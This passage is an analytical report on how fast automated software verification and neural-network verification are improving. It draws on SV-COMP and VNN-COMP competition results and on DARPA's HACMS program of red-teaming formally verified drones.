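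Winning scores by year would not show how fast the tools are improving either, because the rules and categories keep changing. In 2026 the organisers cut the time for confirming a proof from 15 minutes to five. They also stopped accepting an old witness format for proofs about C programs, except from retired tools. SV-COMP plans to make the validation of proofs about termination and some concurrent programs mandatory from 2027, so scores in those categories could fall that year even if every tool gets better.

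The scoring formula also changed in 2025, when nᵢ stopped including void tasks, as Beyer and Strejček (2025) explain in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*. Void tasks are ones the organisers discard, usually because someone changed them after the deadline. No tool can earn points on them, so counting them lowered scores slightly. In 2026, the old formula would have lowered the highest reachability score by only 0.3%, from 14,404 to about 14,362.

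New categories can matter far more. The verifier MLB won the Java contest in 2024, but in 2026 it scored 335, against 1,561 for the winner, JBMC. The organisers had added a second Java category, about runtime exceptions. MLB did not enter it, and the resulting zero halved its normalised score. JBMC won because of the new category, since MLB still beat it by 382 points to 283 on the older kind of Java task.

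A better comparison uses the scores of SV-COMP's 2024 winners on the 2026 tasks.

| Category | 2024 winner | Its score in 2026 | 2026 winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | VeriAbsL (retired) | 14,404 | CPAchecker | 12,866 |
| Memory safety | PredatorHP (retired) | 4,543 | Symbiotic | 4,738 |
| Concurrency | Dartagnan | 3,516 | Deagle | 4,630 |
| Overflow | UAutomizer | 10,831 | UParalizer | 11,049 |
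| Termination | PROTON | 3,368 | PROTON | 3,368 |
| Real software systems | Mopsa | 2,746 | Mopsa | 2,746 |
| All C tasks | UAutomizer | 31,472 | UAutomizer | 31,472 |

Each row compares tools under the same conditions, so the differences it shows are real under the 2026 rules. But only the first two rows compare an old tool with a new one. The other 2024 winners still have active teams, who may have improved them since. Ultimate's *Awards* records that UAutomizer has won the overall ranking four years in a row, which could happen whether tools were improving rapidly or not at all.

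In memory safety, the new winner, Symbiotic, scores 4% higher than the old one, PredatorHP. Symbiotic is much better at programs with arrays (293 points to 103) and much worse at programs with linked lists (130 to 220), where PredatorHP's score is still the best of any tool. After two years of work, the winner handles a broader range of programs, but someone who needed to check linked lists would do better with PredatorHP, which has been retired.

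### The retired tool that beat the winner

In reachability, the retired tool VeriAbsL had the highest score, 12% above CPAchecker's. VeriAbs, an older related tool that is also retired, scored 14,056. VeriAbsL last competed officially in 2024, and its developers may not have left by choice. Beyer and Strejček mention in their 2025 report that licence problems kept out a tool represented by P. Darke of Tata Consultancy Services. Darke is an author of both VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, so the tool was probably one of them.

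VeriAbsL's lead of 1,538 points is uneven. Applying the formula to each of the 14 reachability categories gives:

- programs with arrays: 938 points
- Hardness: 478 points
- the other 12 categories together: 122 points

VeriAbsL was ahead in nine categories and behind in five, including recursive programs and programs derived from hardware designs.

The two tools faced slightly different witness rules. As a retired tool, VeriAbsL could submit proofs in the old format, and the organisers checked them with the previous year's validators. CPAchecker had to use the new format, and 365 of its correct answers scored no points because no validator confirmed them. At CPAchecker's average of 1.6 points per solved task, those answers would have added about 580 points, less than half the gap between the two tools.

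Another active tool, ESBMC-kind, lost much more. It came second with 11,037 points, but validators failed to confirm 2,456 of its correct answers. If nearly all of those were in Hardness, where each task adds little to the score, they would have added about 750 points. At the tool's average rate, they would have added about 3,700, enough to pass VeriAbsL. So the witness rules could account for VeriAbsL's lead in Hardness, and perhaps for its overall lead.

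They are much less likely to account for the lead on arrays, because the rules don't require active or retired tools to provide a witness for a proof about a program with arrays. VeriAbsL scored 449 there and VeriAbs 478, while the best active tool scored 215. The active tools of 2026 are well behind a tool from 2024 on these programs.

This is evidence against rapid progress in reachability since 2024, but it covers only two years, and the record of SAT solvers suggests that there is little improvement in most short periods. It does not show that CPAchecker failed to improve, because testing that would require running its 2024 version on the 2026 tasks. People also still know how to build VeriAbsL, so a forecaster measuring the best available performance should count retired tools. Otherwise the trend can fall simply because a team has left.

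### Retired tools on unfamiliar code

Reruns can also be unfair to old tools. Intel's firmware tasks first appeared in 2025, and the organisers expanded them from 146 to 836 in 2026. Seven verifiers scored below zero on them, all of which had retired before the tasks existed. DIVINE did especially badly, with −7,952 points. Only 178 of the programs are correct, so false alarms can account for at most 2,848 of the lost points, and the rest must have come from at least 160 wrong proofs. Most active tools scored zero because they solved none of the tasks.

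The active teams had seen trial results on this firmware and could make their tools give up instead of answering wrongly. The retired tools had no one to make such changes. Familiarity with the tasks therefore explains part of the difference between old and new tools on recent tasks, so comparing them on those tasks will tend to exaggerate progress. VeriAbsL won despite this handicap, but the reachability tasks in its category did not include the firmware.

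The same results give reason to worry about wrong proofs. When a company runs a verifier on its own code, the verifier's developers have never seen that code, as was the case for the retired tools. DIVINE's failure is an extreme case, and a well-maintained tool would probably do better, but active tools can also fail badly. Nacpa, which chooses among other verifiers, scored −40,158 on Hardness before normalisation. Since every program in Hardness is correct, Nacpa must have raised at least 2,510 false alarms.

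### Finding faults and proving their absence

Verifiers are used both to find faults and to prove their absence, and progress in one need not mean progress in the other. *Six years later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2025) covers only fault-finding. It compares software model checkers, the kind of verifier that enters SV-COMP, with test generators, which try to produce an input that triggers a fault.

The study used existing results from the 2023 editions of SV-COMP and its sister contest for test generators, Test-Comp. It covered 31 model checkers and 13 test generators on 1,173 C programs, each with a known fault. Every tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. A fault counted as found only if a validator confirmed it or a test run reproduced it.

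The best test generator, VeriFuzz, found 964 of the faults (82%), and the second best, FuSeBMC, found 939. The best model checker, PeSCo, found 667 (57%). Only 475 of the faults PeSCo found could be reproduced by running the program, whereas test generators' results all come from actual runs.

Most of VeriFuzz's lead comes from one category of 494 programs derived from hardware designs, where it found 319 faults and PeSCo found 109. On the other 679 programs, the test generators still lead, but by less than they do overall. VeriFuzz found 95% of the faults there, and PeSCo found 82%.

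The result reversed an earlier one. *Software Verification*, Beyer and Lemberger's original study, compared six test generators with four model checkers on 5,693 C programs, and the model checkers did better. The new winners, VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC, both combine fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, with bounded model checking, which uses a solver to search all executions up to a fixed length. Counting only the tools called model checkers would miss this use of verification methods.

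The reversal is weak evidence about the speed of progress, because the two studies used different programs and the new one did not rerun the old tools. The rules of the two contests also affect the scores. VeriFuzz found 964 faults in Test-Comp and 615 in SV-COMP, while ESBMC-kind found 352 in Test-Comp and 660 in SV-COMP. Beyer and Lemberger's main conclusion deserves some trust, since Beyer helps develop one of the model checkers that lost.

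The study has limited use for forecasting proof-based AI safety. Every program in it had a fault, so the results do not measure how well tools prove that a program has none. Better fault-finding would still make software safer and help people correct programs before trying to prove anything about them.

### What the computing limits leave out

SV-COMP's computing limits have stayed fairly stable. The 2023 and 2026 contests used the same processor model, 15-minute time limit and 15 GB memory limit, although the number of processing units per run fell from eight to four. Faster hardware therefore cannot explain recent changes in the results. But keeping the limits stable also means that SV-COMP cannot measure what tools could do with more computing power.

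Longer runs might not help current tools much. UAutomizer used an average of about 57 seconds of processor time for each task it solved, and Goblint, a faster but less precise tool, used about eight seconds for each of its proofs. More parallel computing could help some tools, but they gain little from it under the present limit, because four processors use up the allowance four times as fast. SV-COMP lists a trial category based on elapsed time as coming soon.

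The most important omission is large AI models, which the 15 GB limit excludes without an explicit ban. At two bytes per parameter, a model of about 7.5 billion parameters would fill the 15 GB and leave no room for the verifier, and the largest language models are far bigger. The organisers' description of the machines mentions no graphics processors. Teams must also publish their tools in a form that anyone can download and rerun, which would be difficult for a tool that depends on a model running on a company's servers.

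AI can still affect the results by helping developers write and tune verifiers, as it has for SAT solvers. The limits exclude a large model that reads the program during the contest and proposes invariants. According to its entry in FM-Tools, the catalogue of tools that SV-COMP uses, the verifier AdaptiveSV uses no AI model at run time.

AI systems could therefore greatly reduce the effort needed to prove things about software without changing SV-COMP's scores. The contest also allows no human help during a run, so it cannot measure the expert work behind large proofs like seL4's. Its record is best used to forecast progress in fully automatic verifiers that run for a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

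## How fast is the verification of neural networks improving?

SV-COMP's verifiers check programs that people wrote line by line, whereas a neural network is one long calculation with thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training has set. Without human-written lines to refer to, a specification can only define which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

The most popular property to verify is local robustness, which means that small changes to one image never change the label the network gives it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may rise or fall by one, or stay the same, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits, and a proof must cover all of them. The proof applies only to these slight variations of one picture, and it doesn't show that the label is right.

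Other properties concern small controllers. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five numbers that describe the situation, scores five possible advisories, and issues the one with the lowest score. A typical property specifies a range of situations in which the network must never issue a certain advisory.

### Bounds and branches

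Most of the networks in this field use the function relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A toy network with two of them is

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose the specification is y ≥ −0.5. The simplest method, bound propagation, pushes the range of the input through the network one step at a time.

1. x lies between 0 and 2, so relu(x) does too.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
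3. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2.

The result, −1 to 2, doesn't prove that y ≥ −0.5. It doesn't disprove it either, because no input gives −1. The first term is 0 only when x = 0, and the second is 1 only when x = 2. The method includes −1 in the range because it doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each part. Here the natural split is at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on.

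- If x is between 0 and 1, relu(x − 1) is 0, so y is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, relu(x) is between 1 and 2 and relu(x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2.

In both cases y is at least 0, which proves the property. If one case had failed, the verifier would have split it again.

Each split can double the work. A relu needs a split only if its input could be either negative or positive. One such relu gives two cases, two give four, and thirty give more than a billion. If all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by settling large groups at once, but Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that the computation still grows exponentially with the depth of splitting required. If each level doubles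 the work, a thousand times more computing power allows only ten more levels, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Better bounds help more. Over this range, relu(x) is x and relu(x − 1) is at most x/2, so y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0, and the proof needs no split. For the upper bound, relu(x − 1) is at least a(x − 1) for any a between 0 and 1, which gives y ≤ 2 − a. With a = 0 the bound is 2, and with a = 1 it is 1, the exact maximum. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes slopes like a automatically. These slopes are the α in its name, and the β refers to its method of feeding the conditions from each split back into the bounds.

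### VNN-COMP since 2020

The main record of progress is VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. In 2020 the teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the results and there was no winner. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that by 2021 the organisers were running every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Teams choose between machines of similar cost, and the three main options were the same in 2026 as in 2022.

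| Year | Tools ranked or submitted | Benchmarks | Largest network (parameters) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 0.86 million | none |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

Each benchmark is a set of related tasks, and all benchmarks carry equal weight. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so an answer is worth giving only if it is at least 94% likely to be right, much as in SV-COMP. Unlike in SV-COMP, the organisers draw many of the final tasks at random after the teams have fixed their settings, but teams may still tune a tool for each benchmark.

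The biggest change in method was the early move to graphics processors. Every team used ordinary processors in 2020, but by 2022 the top three all used graphics processors. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) observed in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the best tools were converging on one approach, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. This was still the winning approach in 2026.

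The share of tasks solved is high, but it is weak evidence about the trend. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 main-track tasks (95%) in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,164 of 3,373 (94%) in 2026. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 between the two competitions, so the small fall doesn't mean that the tool got worse.

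Much of the competition's test set is now too easy to measure improvement. In 2026 the winner solved every task in 13 of the 24 main benchmarks. Nearly a third of all tasks come from one benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, solved 46% of the tasks by trying a standard attack and then a round of bound propagation, with no branching.

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, may matter more for a forecast than the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. This is strong evidence that a small team can now reproduce years of engineering quickly, but weak evidence that AI can invent better verification methods, because Vibecheck relies heavily on published methods, including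 α,β-CROWN's way of tuning slopes.

### The same benchmarks a year apart

ACAS Xu, the oldest of several recurring benchmarks, gives the clearest sign of long-term progress. When researchers first verified these networks, in work published in 2017, the tasks took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Newer hardware accounts for an unknown part of the improvement.

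Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results gives a rough picture of recent progress. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by α,β-CROWN and by NeuralSAT, which finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | NeuralSAT 2025 | NeuralSAT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| CORA (simple image networks) | 180 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
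| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 64.5 | 80.0 | 56.0 | 68.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 33.5 | 31.5 |

α,β-CROWN's jump on CIFAR-100 looks like a breakthrough until one looks at NeuralSAT. Both reports list exactly the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If the listing is right, and not just a line copied from the year before, NeuralSAT's results changed only because the tasks and rules did. It gained 12.5 points on CIFAR-100, so most of α,β-CROWN's 15.5 probably came from easier tasks. On TinyImageNet the same reasoning runs the other way. NeuralSAT lost 8.5 points, which suggests harder tasks, and α,β-CROWN still gained one.

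The best tool seems to have improved modestly on some image networks in a year and not at all on the vision transformers. One year is too short to establish a rate. Brix and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing benchmarks and heavy tuning make yearly progress hard to track, and suggested keeping one hard benchmark fixed to track it. In 2026, the organisers still listed this as a future idea.

Another way to make progress is to train networks that are easier to verify. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen used recent methods for doing this and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. Only 5% ran out of time. But these networks are less accurate. One labels 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and is provably robust on 66% when each pixel value can change by up to two steps. With eight steps allowed, a network of the same design labels 57% correctly and is provably robust on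 35%.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found that some counterexamples made a network violate its specification on the computer that ran the verifier but not on the computer that checked the answer. This happened because computers store numbers with limited precision and different hardware can round them differently, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input.

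The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers scored everything twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the entrants that only fifth and sixth place swapped. But the number of wrong answers rose from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, whose developer says that its "proofs" are not sound.

On CIFAR-100 under exact scoring, a tool called NNV came first with 190 of the 200 properties proved, and α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples. Those add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 properties, and both earned points for them. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and it fell from first place to last. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may have caused the errors.

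A tolerance slightly changes the specification, so a tool can lose points for a proof that was correct under the original. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when run on a fixed reference program. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points but doesn't refute the proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network.

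A "proof" from one of these verifiers guarantees less than a proof of a theorem in Lean. Most of the verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but the network people actually run is a program that rounds. Bentley's proof of binary search had the same kind of gap, because it treated a machine's whole numbers like those of mathematics. The verifiers round too, and in 2023 Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of them accounted for their own rounding. PyRAT's developers now say that PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Entrants also don't have to supply a proof that a small checker could confirm, though the organisers hope to require one eventually.

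For many properties, the rounding is harmless. In the toy network, the verifier proved y ≥ 0 when it needed only y ≥ −0.5, so rounding errors would have to add up to 0.5 before they mattered. Verifiers could require a safety margin like that everywhere, but they would then prove fewer properties. Without a margin, an attacker could search for the borderline inputs.

### Networks that control physical systems

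Proving that a controller keeps an aircraft safe takes more than a proof about one decision, because each command changes the aircraft's position, which becomes part of the next input. A verifier has to follow the whole set of possible positions through many steps, and any overestimate of that set at one step carries over into the next.

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition on the verification of physical systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. A typical task is to show that a car keeps a safe distance for a set period. The category has no overall ranking, so there is no single score to follow from year to year.

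VNN-COMP has a few similar tasks, in which the network includes a model of the physical system. One set of 12 covers control problems with two to six changing quantities. The property must hold in every allowed state, which is a much stronger claim than robustness around one image. One tool solved all 12 in 2025, and three tools did in 2026. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 of its tasks and no other tool solved any. Vibecheck also solved all 80 in 2026.

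These are real gains, at least for the tools behind the leader, but the networks are tiny. The drone's network has 275 parameters. The drone test also replaces the physics with a second small neural network trained to imitate it, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### How far away are language models?

The table compares some of the networks in VNN-COMP 2026 with a large language model. "Inputs that vary" is the number of input values the verifier allows to change.

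| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | some advisories never come first | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | same label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | same label | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | picture shows a car at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
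| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | same label | 18 of 18 |
| Large language model | hundreds of billions | the whole prompt | none agreed | – |

Dolcetti and colleagues give a few million parameters as the upper end for the competition's networks. VGG16, an older image classifier, is well above that, though most of the other networks fit their range. A language model with 500 billion parameters would be about 3,600 times larger than VGG16 and more than six million times larger than the vision transformers.

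It is hard to say how fast this gap is closing. The largest network in VNN-COMP grew 160-fold between 2020 and 2022, and at that pace it would have reached 500 billion parameters in 2025, but it hasn't grown since 2022. I wouldn't extrapolate from either period, because the size of the largest network depends on which networks people happen to propose.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 task but only 61.5% of those for the vision transformers, which are about 1,800 times smaller. This is partly because the transformer benchmark excluded easy cases, while some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel change.

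#### Attempts on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than relu networks. A relu is made of two straight lines, but a transformer's attention layers multiply changing quantities together and pass them through curved functions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had to shrink its transformers to two or three layers and replace one standard component with a simpler one. The resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even with these simplifications, the winner's share barely moved between 2025 and 2026.

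Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties in 2026, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. I doubt they are all correct. The benchmark excludes images for which its creators found a counterexample, so a tool that answered "true" every time would probably get a perfect score. On a different benchmark, where eight of the 72 properties are false, the organisers penalised ACT on seven of those eight. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team had already found that a well-established verifier, Marabou, could report proofs about these same transformers when counterexamples existed.

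Some researchers are already trying to verify language models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper on bounding methods for large GPT models, written by NeuralSAT's two team members and a co-author. But none of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 includes a network that generates text.

#### The missing property

Even a verifier that could handle 500 billion parameters would still need a property to prove. Robustness works for images because changing every pixel by one step leaves the picture looking the same, so the label should stay the same too. With text, a small change can alter the meaning, as when someone adds the word "not" to a prompt, and a good model should respond to it. Robustness also applies only near inputs that someone has chosen in advance, while users type prompts that nobody has seen before. Some properties of a language model can be stated exactly, such as never outputting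 a certain string of characters, but nobody has a formula for the outputs that would help someone build a weapon.

safeNLP, the benchmark closest to language, shows what people can currently prove. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark takes a sentence and variations with the same meaning, and uses a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then has to prove that the network correctly classifies everything in the smallest box around those points. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 tasks, finding a proof for 418 and a counterexample for 662. The proofs cover a network of about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers or a new phrasing of the question that falls outside the box.

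## What did DARPA's high-assurance drone program show?

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tested whether proved properties would stop an attacker, which verification competitions cannot do. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, proved parts of it correct, and let professional hackers attack the result. The hackers had easily taken over the original aircraft. They never took over the rebuilt ones, but they found serious weaknesses that the proofs did not cover.

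### The vehicles and the rules

HACMS researchers developed their methods on open vehicles that everyone in the program could study, and engineers with access to restricted vehicles then applied the methods to those. The air team's open vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter, and its restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The ground vehicles included a research robot called the Landshark, an American-built car and a self-driving truck, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017).

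The air team came from Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and Data61, the Australian group behind the seL4 kernel. The red team came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security.

According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the red team had all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The program had three 18-month phases, and the red team assessed the vehicles before the first phase and after each phase. All three authors managed the program for DARPA, so they had reason to present it favorably. But the program's rules gave the red team more knowledge than most real attackers start with.

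### How the engineers rebuilt the aircraft

Each aircraft has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. On the original helicopter, the mission software was one large program running on Linux, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes how engineers rebuilt this software in four steps.

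1. *Contain the old software.* Engineers ran it unchanged in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the next step possible.
2. *Divide it.* They split the software into partitions, including one for the ground-station link and one for the camera, with only a few narrow channels between them.
3. *Rewrite the critical parts.* Small new programs took over communication, encryption and mission commands. The camera software stayed on Linux, along with any flaws it had.
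4. *Assess the whole.* The engineers worked out how much protection the partitions and the new programs gave together.

The design relies on seL4 to isolate the partitions. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it has permission, and the kernel's proof shows that no program can gain more permissions than the system's policy allows. On the quadcopter, only one component could pass outside commands to the flight computer, and it first checked that each command came from the real operator. An attacker who controlled the camera could send false data to other programs but had no direct route to the motors.

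The engineers wrote most of the critical programs in Ivory, a new language from Galois. Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause most memory faults. For instance, its arrays have a fixed length, and its programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. The compiler turns an Ivory program into C code that accesses only its own memory.

Attackers often get into a system by sending a message that its parser, the routine that reads incoming data, mishandles. DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, reports that researchers formally verified parsers to ensure that they behave as intended on every possible input.

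The last part of the method was a model of the whole system. Engineers described each aircraft's components and connections in a modelling language, and a tool called AGREE checked the description. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, explains that every component has a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. AGREE either proves that the system meets its own contract as long as every component does, or produces a counterexample. The air team used it on the rules that decide which ground station may give the helicopter which commands. Another tool used the same model to generate the code that joins the components, so that the finished aircraft would match the design.

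### Which parts had proofs?

DARPA's case study reports that the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code with formal methods. For code written in Ivory, the standard guarantee is that certain kinds of fault, especially memory faults, cannot occur. It doesn't show that the code does the right thing, so the 80,000 figure shouldn't be read as a count of lines proved correct. The table summarises what the air team did and did not prove.

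| Part | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | behaves as specified and keeps partitions apart | start-up code; absence of timing leaks |
| Programs in Ivory | no memory faults | for most of the code, that it does the right thing |
| Architecture model | the system keeps its contract if every component does | the full link from the model to the security of the real aircraft |
| Build tool | some of the message-passing code it produces | most of the tool |
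| Flight computer's operating system | eChronos, on the quadcopter | VxWorks, on the helicopter |
| Linux and the camera software | nothing | everything |

The researchers also proved some properties of the quadcopter as a whole. Fisher and colleagues report that it has no memory faults, drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The last guarantee doesn't cover jammed messages, because they never arrive.

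The hardware of the helicopter's flight computer required VxWorks, a commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. The compromise was sensible, but it left an unverified system dependent on a verified one for protection.

*Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists three limits of the kernel's proof that remained two years after HACMS ended. The proof did not cover the kernel's start-up, it used a simplified model of memory hardware and caches, and it did not rule out timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. seL4's developers also acknowledge that their tools do not yet provide an overall proof of system security, and an informal argument still had to connect the separate proofs.

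### The attacks

In the first assessment, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and take control of the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour because of memory faults and poor configuration in components from other suppliers. The team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

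After the first phase, the red team spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, and failed. After the second phase, it failed to break into either aircraft remotely. The researchers then gave it full administrator rights in the Linux partition that ran the camera software, where it could run any code it liked for six weeks. It could wreck the camera software, but not escape the partition or disturb the flight. The result was the same in a test where it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air.

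The best-known test took place in February 2017, when the helicopter flew a course around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with people aboard. It was attacked with malicious camera software meant to change its route and a virus on a USB stick meant to spread through the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA's case study lists two test pilots on board, while seL4's developers mention one safety pilot, so the two accounts may describe different flights. Either way, the organisers were confident enough to risk lives. This flight is weaker evidence than the six-week assessments, though, because it seems to have used two attacks chosen in advance instead of letting attackers search freely for weaknesses.

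In 2021, DARPA invited outsiders to attack a working quadcopter that a Collins Aerospace team brought, with flight disabled, to the hacker convention DEF CON. According to Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, visitors got Wi-Fi access to the virtual machine on the mission computer and had to break out of it to read or change the encryption keys that protected the aircraft's communications. Ray Richards of DARPA told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody succeeded. Gernot Heiser (2021), of the group behind the seL4 kernel, announced that it had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

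That is a strong conclusion to draw from a short event. The village was open from 10:00 to 16:00 on two days, so nobody had more than 12 hours with the aircraft, and the organisers' accounts do not include the number of people who tried. The challenge usefully brought in attackers with different habits from the red team's, but it could not match the red team's six weeks of full-time work.

### What the red team still found

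According to DARPA's case study, the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, concludes that the vehicles still had vulnerabilities at the end of the program.

Draper judged that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. In the verified components it assessed in the last phase, it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of the isolation between partitions, which are the kinds of failure the proofs were meant to exclude. The problems it found came from wrong specifications, insecure communications and misuse of the tools.

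#### Specifications that missed the point

A geofence is software that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that the air team added one to both aircraft in the third phase and proved the helicopter's version functionally correct. Yet Draper found a geofence violation on an air vehicle. Draper does not name the aircraft or explain what happened, but it classifies the violation as a case where the specification did not match what people wanted. A geofence can meet its specification and still fail in this way. For instance, if the specification requires an aircraft to turn back when it reaches the boundary, the aircraft may cross the boundary while turning.

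Draper also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the specification poorly modelled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Simple physics shows how such an error can let a vehicle crash despite a valid proof. A vehicle that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose it travels at 10 metres per second and the model assumes it slows by 8 metres per second every second.

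- The model gives a stopping distance of 100/16 = 6.25 metres, so the vehicle starts to brake when an obstacle is 6.25 metres away.
- If the real brakes are half as strong, the vehicle needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres.
- It therefore hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 6.25), or about 7 metres per second.

A verifier could correctly prove that the vehicle in the model never hits anything, yet the real vehicle could still crash if the world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings and the vehicle's physics, is wrong. A faster or more reliable verifier would not find that mistake.

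Carnegie Mellon's team, which worked on HACMS ground vehicles, had a partial solution. Its software checked that the nearest obstacle was further away than the maximum stopping distance. It also compared the vehicle's behaviour with the model during the drive, and switched to a safe mode if they didn't match. In a live demonstration, the Landshark stopped safely in front of an obstacle. A check like this can catch some errors in a model, but it may not reveal weak brakes until the vehicle is already braking. Draper doesn't state whether the vehicle that crashed was running this software.

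#### Communications left out of scope

Early in the program, the organisers ruled many aspects of communications security out of scope. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, Draper found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. This is a poor result because the vehicles are controlled by radio. Draper does not blame the tools, because nobody had claimed that they produced secure communication protocols.

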